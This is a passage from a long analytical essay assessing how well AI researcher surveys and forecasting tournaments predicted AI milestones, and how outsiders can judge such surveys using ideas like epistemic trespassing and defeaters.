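Respondents estimated when each task would become "feasible", which Grace and colleagues defined as the point at which one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Under this definition, it is easier to show that a task is feasible than to show that it isn't. A lab that wins a contest has proved that winning was feasible, but if no AI has beaten the best players of Angry Birds, the reason may be that no big lab has made it a priority.

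### The 2016 forecasts by early 2023

Patrick Levermore of the research group Rethink Priorities scored the 2016 forecasts in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI* (2023). By his count, respondents had expected about nine of 32 tasks to be feasible by then, and labs had publicly achieved ten.

Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all the tasks, where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The respondents' medians scored 0.21. Lengthening every forecast waiting time by a factor of 1.5 worsened the score to 0.26, and shortening them by the same factor worsened it to 0.29. On average, then, the forecast dates were not much too early or too late.

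However, the forecasts behind that average had large errors in both directions. Respondents gave eight tasks at least an even chance by early 2023, but AI had achieved only four of them by then. The other four were folding laundry and three kinds of computer game. AI had also achieved six tasks that respondents did not give an even chance until about 2026. Most of the six involved language or code, such as transcribing speech, answering open-ended questions and writing simple Python programs. These six account for about 70% of the total penalty in the Brier score, though Levermore's method exaggerates that share by counting any probability between 10% and 50% as 10%.

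The blogger Scott Alexander, commenting on the post, agreed that the 2016 respondents had done well but called the 2022 forecasts "total garbage". The 2022 respondents had estimated that AI was about five years away from doing several tasks that ChatGPT could do within months, and at least one that AI had clearly done already. He suspected that the 2016 group had been lucky. Many researchers may not know what AI can do outside their own specialty, and a larger sample cannot correct for that. As few as 24 people estimated when AI would be able to do some of the tasks in 2016, about a tenth of the number in 2023.

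### Eight tasks in December 2026

The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reached 50%. The 2016 questionnaire did not include four of the tasks.

| Task | What it requires | 2016 forecast | 2023 forecast | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment site | Build a site from scratch with "frontend, backend, and secure payment integration", without more human input | – | By 2028 | Almost certainly met |
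| Bestseller | Write a novel or story "good enough to make it to the New York Times best-seller list" | 2049 | About 2030 | Not demonstrated |
| Putnam | Perform "as well as the best human entrants" in the mathematics contest | 2050 | By 2033 | Met in 2025 |
| Security flaw | From a one-sentence instruction, find and patch a flaw in an open-source project with over 100,000 users | – | By 2033 | Met in substance in 2025 |
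| Laundry | Fold it "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" | 2022 | By 2033 | Not demonstrated |
| Machine learning paper | From a one-sentence question, do a study and write a paper that a leading conference could accept, without more human input | – | 2042 | Open |
| Publishable theorems | "Routinely and autonomously" prove theorems fit for top journals, and think of the theorems too | 2059 | 2045 | Open |
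| Famous problem | Solve one from a list of long-unsolved problems "without more input from humans" | – | 2050 | Solved, but with human input |

Someone who gives an event a 50% chance by 2028 also thinks it could happen in 2026, so the early arrival of the payment site counts only slightly against the respondents. The forecast for the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, counts more against them, because the median respondent in 2016 gave AI only a 10% chance of matching the best entrants by 2031. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best human scored 90. Those problems were already public, but a system from the start-up Axiom solved all 12 problems of the December 2025 contest within days.

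The best evidence on security flaws comes from a contest held by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the August 2025 final, autonomous systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real open-source software and wrote patches for 11. The systems were built for this purpose, so a strict judge might say they had more than a one-sentence instruction.

Laundry folding is the clearest example of a forecast that was too early. The 2016 respondents gave robots an even chance of managing it by 2022, and Levermore found no robot that could do it in 2023. In company demonstrations from 2024 and 2025, robots folded clothes, but far more slowly than a shop employee.

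### Novels before theorems

In 2023, respondents expected AI to write a bestseller about 15 years before it could routinely produce publishable theorems and about 20 years before it solved a famous open problem. AI produced the mathematics much sooner than they expected.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Both problems are among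 the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the survey question gave as an example.

No novel known to be written by AI appears to have reached the *New York Times* bestseller list by early December 2026. This doesn't prove that AI can't write a good enough one, since sales also depend on an author's name and marketing, and a writer who used AI might not admit it. But respondents expected AI to produce such a novel two decades before it solved the famous problem, and at best it has come as far with the novel as with the problem.

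The mistake seems to have grown after ChatGPT appeared. In the 2016 forecasts, the gap between the bestseller and publishable theorems was only ten years. Between 2022 and 2023, among respondents who named years, the average date for a bestseller moved six years earlier after Grace and colleagues trimmed extreme answers, while the date for theorems did not move. Respondents had seen a chatbot write fluent prose and make silly errors in arithmetic, and apparently assumed that the difference would last. One advantage of mathematics over fiction is that a computer can check a proof, which lets a model try many approaches and learn from those that work.

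Nonresponse is unlikely to explain so large an error. The researchers who ignored the email would have to hold radically different views on mathematics from those who replied, and there was almost no difference between the old and new venues on either of the mathematical tasks compared.

### "Without more input from humans"

Deciding whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis meets the survey's definition takes some knowledge of mathematics. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started in a simpler setting and then steered the search towards one where he might combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. On a literal reading, the definition does not allow this much human input.

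But "feasible" is defined by what a lab could do within a year, so the question is whether Claude could have managed without Alpöge. Choosing the simpler setting may have been the decisive insight, or the model might have tried it anyway. A critic would need the record of their work and enough number theory to tell a routine instruction from an important idea. Repeating the experiment without him would not help if the new model had learned from the published proof. A fairer test would be to give a model the remaining problems on the list without human help.

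The other open verdicts raise similar difficulties. AI must prove publishable theorems "routinely", so one success isn't enough, and it must also think of the theorems, whereas Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859. For the machine learning paper, one of three AI-written papers submitted by the Japanese company Sakana AI passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference in 2025. However, workshops have lower standards than the conferences themselves, and Sakana's staff had chosen which papers to submit. Even the payment site is hard to judge, because it must be "secure". A customer can see that a payment went through, but only someone who understands security can tell whether the site would expose card details to an attacker.

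These doubts affect the verdicts more than the direction of the errors. The 2050 forecast for the famous problem would be about right only if AI continued to need help from someone like Alpöge for more than twenty years.

### The tournament's near-term forecasts

The XPT's questions are easier to score because they were about what would happen, not what would be feasible. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results for the 38 of 172 questions that had an answer by then. They covered four AI benchmarks, along with other indicators of AI progress. Three were scores on the standard tests MATH (contest problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached that level in July 2025.

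| Outcome | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four benchmarks, and the superforecasters did so by more. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt recalls that an earlier forecasting project's first forecasts for MATH and MMLU were also far too low, and that he and the experts he talked to had underestimated progress too. The four XPT errors are not independent, however, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would probably have got all four wrong.

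Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, so the AI results do not show that experts are better forecasters in general. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters forecast $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which happened to be right for AI.

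The results also test the idea that averaging many guesses cancels out their errors. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical participant's, so combining answers helped. But the median did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

### How long a task AI can finish

LEAP's eighth wave asked about a trend of this kind. METR measures the longest software task that a model completes 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a human expert needs. The record was 1.5 hours when the wave opened on 20 April 2026. Experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, the superforecasters' was 3.5 and the public's was 3.

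On 8 May, three days before the wave closed, METR estimated the Mythos preview's 80% time horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute pointed out that this was already within the range of the experts' and superforecasters' predictions, with more than seven months of the year left. By December, the strongest models often succeeded at day-long tasks. Nobody had measured their success rate on those tasks at 80%, but the forecasts for the end of the year were almost certainly too low.

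The experts' forecast of a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December implied a doubling about every seven months, close to the trend METR had reported in 2025. But on a second question, their median date for reaching eight hours was 2030, which implied little more than one further doubling in the next three or four years. They seem to have extended the trend for a few months and then assumed that it would slow sharply. The superforecasters chose 2028, so on this question they expected faster progress than the experts did.

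### What the errors mean for HLMI and the 5%

Since 2022, forecasts of AI's progress in language, mathematics and software have mostly been too late. The clearest examples of forecasts that were too early concern robots and, in the 2016 survey, games. This record gives some reason to expect HLMI well before 2047. Of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, the three with the latest dates were the famous problem, publishable theorems and the machine learning paper. If AI is managing the tasks that respondents considered hardest before the others, a respondent who learned this would have good reason to choose an earlier date for HLMI.

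But HLMI requires machines to do every task, so it can arrive only when they master the last one. The same evidence suggests that respondents were poor judges of which tasks are hard for machines. They expected AI to be able to install the wiring in a house by 2040, before it could write a good research paper. If they underestimated the difficulty of physical work as badly as they overestimated that of mathematics, the date for HLMI could be right or even too early. However, AI that does research might speed up robotics, in which case earlier progress in research would also bring physical tasks forward. The milestones therefore weaken both the 2047 forecast for HLMI and the much later one for FAOL, but they do not establish a better date for either.

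No event so far can test the 5% risk figure. AI Impacts put a time limit on only one of its three extinction questions, and it was 100 years. If the danger is spread evenly over the century, a total risk of 5% implies a 99.8% chance of surviving the first three years, and a total risk of 50% implies a 97.9% chance. Surviving those years is therefore very little evidence for the lower estimate, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.02. Most people who worry about extinction expect the danger to come from far more capable systems, which makes the early years even less informative.

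The XPT found no relationship between people's accuracy on near-term questions and their estimates of existential risk, so that accuracy does not help in judging the risk estimates either. The errors about mathematics are a reason to trust respondents' understanding of AI less, but they do not show whether 5% is too high or too low. A researcher who had counted on decades of safety work before HLMI might now give a higher number, while one who expects the same AI systems to do much of that work might give a lower one.

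## What a critic can show without knowing machine learning

Anyone who reads the surveys carefully can check many of the criticisms of them, but some take more knowledge, such as the mathematics needed to judge whether an AI-assisted proof meets a survey's definition. Yarrow Bouchard's post about LEAP contains both kinds. Her point that a predicted share of panelists' votes is not a probability takes only logic to check. Assessing her objection that the "slow" scenario assumed far too much progress requires knowing what AI could do in 2025 and how fast it was improving.

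Other criticisms concern how respondents understood a question. A critic needs experiments or interviews with respondents to settle these, since neither logic nor knowledge of machine learning can.

| What it takes to settle | Criticism | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, logic or the survey's design | Only 162 people answered the 2022 question about extinction | Wrong: the software gave other people other versions |
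| | LEAP's predicted vote share is not a probability | Right, and the institute corrected it |
| | The dates for all tasks and all occupations contradict each other | Right, if occupations consist of tasks |
| | One enthusiastic group dominated Müller and Bostrom's pooled results | Right |
| | Naming another worry first does not mean dismissing extinction, as a UCL headline implied | Right |
| | With 15% responding, mild selection could lower the 5% median | Right, but nobody knows how much selection there was |
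| | Two tables in the ESPAI appendix conflict | Right, and the public data could show which is wrong |
| Experiments or interviews | "5%" may mean "small, but I don't know how small" | Open: the evidence comes from the public, not from AI researchers |
| | Respondents understand "task" more narrowly than "occupation" | Open |
| | People who name years give earlier dates than people who give probabilities | Right, but nobody knows which form is more accurate |
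| | LEAP's three scenarios anchored the answers | No published test |
| | The extinction questions mix extinction with loss of control | Right, but the share of each is unknown |
| | The extinction questions push people towards alarm | Open |
| Knowledge of AI | LEAP's "slow" scenario assumed too much progress | Weaker now for software and mathematics, open for household robots |
| | ESPAI leaves out ethics specialists and lab staff who do not publish | Right, but the effect on the answers is unknown |
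| | Respondents should not have to assume that HLMI will exist | Depends on how likely HLMI is |

Some criticisms need more knowledge the further one takes them. A critic who knows no machine learning can point out that machines able to do every task should be able to do every job, so the forecasts of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations contradict each other. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) even described its own headline date as "biasedly" leaving out the answers about occupations. But even this criticism has a disputed premise, since Connacher Murphy of LEAP and the ESPAI team both consider it debatable whether tasks and occupations are equivalent. Finding out why the two groups answered so differently would require questioning respondents. The critic also can't decide which date is closer to the truth, because that requires knowing how hard the last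 jobs are to automate.

The ESPAI team has done some of the interviewing itself. According to AI Impacts, test respondents said aloud what they thought the questions meant as they filled in the questionnaire. A critic with no knowledge of AI could also use the survey's public data to partly test how easily context affects the risk answers. About half of the respondents, chosen at random, rated dangers such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction, and the critic could compare their answers about the long-run effects of HLMI with everyone else's.

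### Judging outside one's own field

Philosophers have studied when people should trust their own judgement on questions outside their field. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), Ballantyne defines trespassers as people who are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they are not. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer.

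According to Ballantyne, an expert needs enough of the relevant evidence and enough skill to interpret it. He calls a question "hybridized" if answering it takes evidence or skills from more than one field. What AI researchers really believe about extinction is such a question. Survey methodologists know how to sample and question people, but deciding whose opinion is informed takes knowledge of AI.

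He argues that people who know they lack another field's evidence or skills have a reason to be less confident, unless they have a defence. He considers three:

- The other field has nothing relevant to add.
- Their own field's evidence settles the matter.
- Their skills carry over to the other field.

Ballantyne thinks trespassers can rarely rely on any of these, but the first two work well for Bouchard's point about vote shares. No fact about neural networks affects whether a predicted 55% of the vote is a 55% chance of winning, and the algebra is conclusive. In a footnote about Socrates, Ballantyne says that spotting a contradiction in what someone says may not be trespassing.

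He also counts conditional claims as within the speaker's own field. A statistician, for example, can calculate how far the 2023 ESPAI results would change if worried researchers were 1.37 times as likely to answer. But claiming that they actually were requires evidence about AI researchers.

It is harder to dismiss AI forecasting as a whole. AI Impacts reports the objection that even AI experts have no valid technical basis for predicting the future of AI. If that were true, critics could ignore AI expertise altogether. But Ballantyne warns that it is much easier to call another field worthless than to recognise reliably when it is. Testing the objection would require comparing the forecasts with what AI has done, which takes knowledge of AI.

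Professional survey researchers would have the strongest case that their skills carry over to surveys of AI researchers. Ballantyne reviews psychological research suggesting that skills transfer best between similar settings. In a 1991 study, Samuel Wineburg asked historians and high school students to explain events at a battle of the American Revolution from fragmentary, conflicting documents. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other subjects still did better than the students. An experienced pollster surveying AI researchers for the first time is in a similar position to those other historians.

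People can also apply a skill where it doesn't apply. When experimenters told middle school students that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters answered with a number. Holding ESPAI to the response-rate thresholds of medical journals may be a subtler version of this mistake, since response rates are poor indicators of bias.

In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley are more lenient than Ballantyne. They argue that trespassers have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise. But a justified trespasser must also know whom to defer to, and must take experts' opinions and debates very seriously. Bouchard's objection to the slow scenario is weaker by this standard. She gave AGI less than a 0.1% chance of arriving by the end of 2032, while ESPAI respondents had on average given HLMI, a more demanding milestone,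 a 10% chance by 2027. She could still be right, but anyone who disagrees this strongly with a field needs to explain how it went so wrong.

### AI researchers and survey organisers as trespassers

The same standards apply to people who know AI well and make claims about surveys. When Thomas Dietterich and Tim van Erven criticised ESPAI in Scientific American, they were well placed to judge whether HLMI is a sensible assumption. Their careers in machine learning give them no special authority on whether the wording raises other people's estimates, because that is a question about survey method. Their accounts of their own reactions are still useful evidence, because they belong to the population the survey describes.

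Grace and colleagues also asked 671 ESPAI respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research. About 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". The respondents know the research, but few are likely to have studied what the public fears or why.

AI Impacts calls the quality of its methodology "exceptionally high". It responds to the suggestion that such work couldn't get into an academic journal by saying that the *Journal of AI Research* published the nearly identical 2016 survey, so the method had essentially passed peer review. But the referees of an AI journal are more likely to be experts on AI than on questionnaires, so publication there is better evidence that the questions make sense to AI researchers than that the sampling and wording are sound.

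Ballantyne proposes learning the other field or working with someone who knows it. He compares such collaboration to an easement, a legal right to cross someone else's land. For a survey of AI researchers, a survey methodologist and a machine learning researcher would write the questions together. On a smaller scale, a critic could ask a few machine learning researchers to explain their answers.

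Choosing the right partner is itself a problem. *No trespassing! Abandoning the novice/expert problem* argues that outsiders cannot fully apply the usual tests for deciding which experts to trust, because applying them takes real expertise. The Noahpinion blog post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* raises a related objection to Ballantyne, asking who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. No single discipline has an obvious claim to the question of whether AI will be catastrophic.

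Even within AI, answers depend on which experts are asked. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from universities and the companies building the most advanced systems. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers may know more about unreleased systems, or their companies may attract people who already expect the most from AI. A critic who does not know the field has little basis for choosing between these explanations, and 25 interviews are too few to show how large the difference between the groups is.

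### An unreliable source can still be right

A critic who shows that a survey is unreliable has not shown that the opposite of its findings is true. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock distinguishes two kinds of counter-evidence, which he calls defeaters. In his example, an ornithologist named Herbert says that not all swans are white. Someone who has seen a great many swans, all of them white, has a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that Herbert's conclusion is false.

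Suppose that Simon, who is reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark is an undercutting defeater, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, gives a reason to doubt that the usual connection between premises and conclusion holds in a particular case. The remark removes the reason to believe Herbert, but it is not evidence that all swans are white, because Herbert may have been right by accident.

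Most criticisms of the 5% median weaken it as evidence without supporting a different estimate. If people write 5% because they can't think of a suitable smaller number, their answers are poor evidence that they believe the risk is 5%. That does not show that the risk is 0.005%, or that researchers privately think it is. The superforecasters' much lower median for extinction from AI does support a lower estimate, though critics can question its reliability too.

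The Scientific American headline "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks" goes beyond the criticisms in the article. Knowing that a survey exaggerates a risk requires knowing roughly how large the risk is. The critics in the article give reasons to distrust the questions, but none offers a better-supported estimate.

Suppose a minister thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 4. She reads a survey and judges that its result is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Her odds rise to 3 to 4, or about 43%. If a critic then convinces her that the survey is worthless, she should return to 20%. To go lower, she needs evidence that is more likely if AI is safe. If it were twice as likely, her odds would fall to 1 to 8, or about 11%.

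A criticism that identifies the direction of a survey's bias can show which way to adjust an estimate, as well as weaken confidence in the survey. If worried researchers were more likely to answer the 2023 ESPAI, that is a reason to lower one's estimate of how worried the field is, and it makes the field's opinion weaker evidence of danger.

Further information can answer an objection to a survey. For example, the figure of 162 answers is no longer a reason to distrust the 2022 results once critics learn how the survey software assigned questions.

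Another of Pollock's examples resembles the conflict over dates. Jones comes into a windowless room and says it is raining, then Smith, who is just as reliable, says it is not. Pollock argues that someone with no other information should form no belief about the weather. The ESPAI respondents asked when AI could do all tasks and those asked when it could do all occupations were equally trustworthy on average, because the software assigned them at random. Someone with no other evidence should therefore believe neither 2047 nor 2116, though they can still accept whatever the two groups agree on.

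### Whether method alone justifies heavy discounting

A critic can argue for discounting the surveys heavily without knowing any machine learning. A survey can measure a belief only if respondents have one. People who know their own height give roughly the same height whether they are asked in centimetres or inches. AI researchers' dates for what seems to be the same event differed by decades depending on how the question was worded. Averaging more answers doesn't help, because a wording can push everyone who sees it in the same direction.

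Stable results across rounds do not refute this argument. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median estimates were a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions and a 20% chance of explosive technological progress, both within two years of HLMI. But people who make up answers on the spot may well give similar answers whenever they see the same wording. The questionnaire could therefore produce consistent results while measuring the effect of its wording more than any settled belief.

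Defenders of the surveys can accept much of this argument about dates and still object to discounting every answer equally, because some answers changed very little when the wording did. In 2023 the ESPAI team asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave one group a definition that also included work on bias in AI models. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly, and 70% of the 1,329 respondents wanted society to give such research more priority. This was an easy test because the change in wording was small, but it is still a reason to judge each question separately.

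The defenders' best argument is that examining a survey's method rarely shows how large a correction its results need, or even in which direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, while critics in Scientific American worry about a bias towards alarm. Both could be true, since someone can expect AI to be powerful and dangerous. An outsider who suspected in 2023 that respondents were too enthusiastic would naturally have moved the forecast dates later. For mathematics, this would have made the forecasts less accurate, because AI solved a famous open problem decades sooner than respondents expected.

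People who ignore a survey have to rely on something else, usually an impression of what experts think. Such impressions can be badly wrong if they come from an unusual group, such as the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

AI researchers may not know how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far they differed from the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, 44% said "not much" and 10% said "a lot". Yet in the pooled forecasts that AI Impacts published in 2024, the middle half of the probabilities for full automation by 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%. Pooling accounts for some of that spread, and "a lot" is vague, but respondents seem to have underestimated the disagreement. A critic who relies on a few conversations with AI researchers would probably underestimate it too.

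Both sides agree that the exact figures are unreliable, but they disagree about what to believe as a result. Someone who heavily discounts the surveys returns to their earlier view and treats it as the safe default. A defender replies that the earlier view was also a guess, and that nobody has tested it for wording effects or checked whose opinions it left out. People with good independent evidence about AI lose little by ignoring a weak survey, but those who rely on headlines and a few acquaintances may lose more.

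They also disagree about whether an answer invented on the spot is informative. A researcher who makes up a date in thirty seconds still draws on years of experience with AI, but the wording of the question may influence the answer more than that experience does. One way to test this would be to show the tasks group and the occupations group each other's question and let them revise their answers. If their dates became similar, that would mean respondents shared some judgement that the original wording obscured. If the dates stayed decades apart, there would be a much stronger case for giving them little weight.
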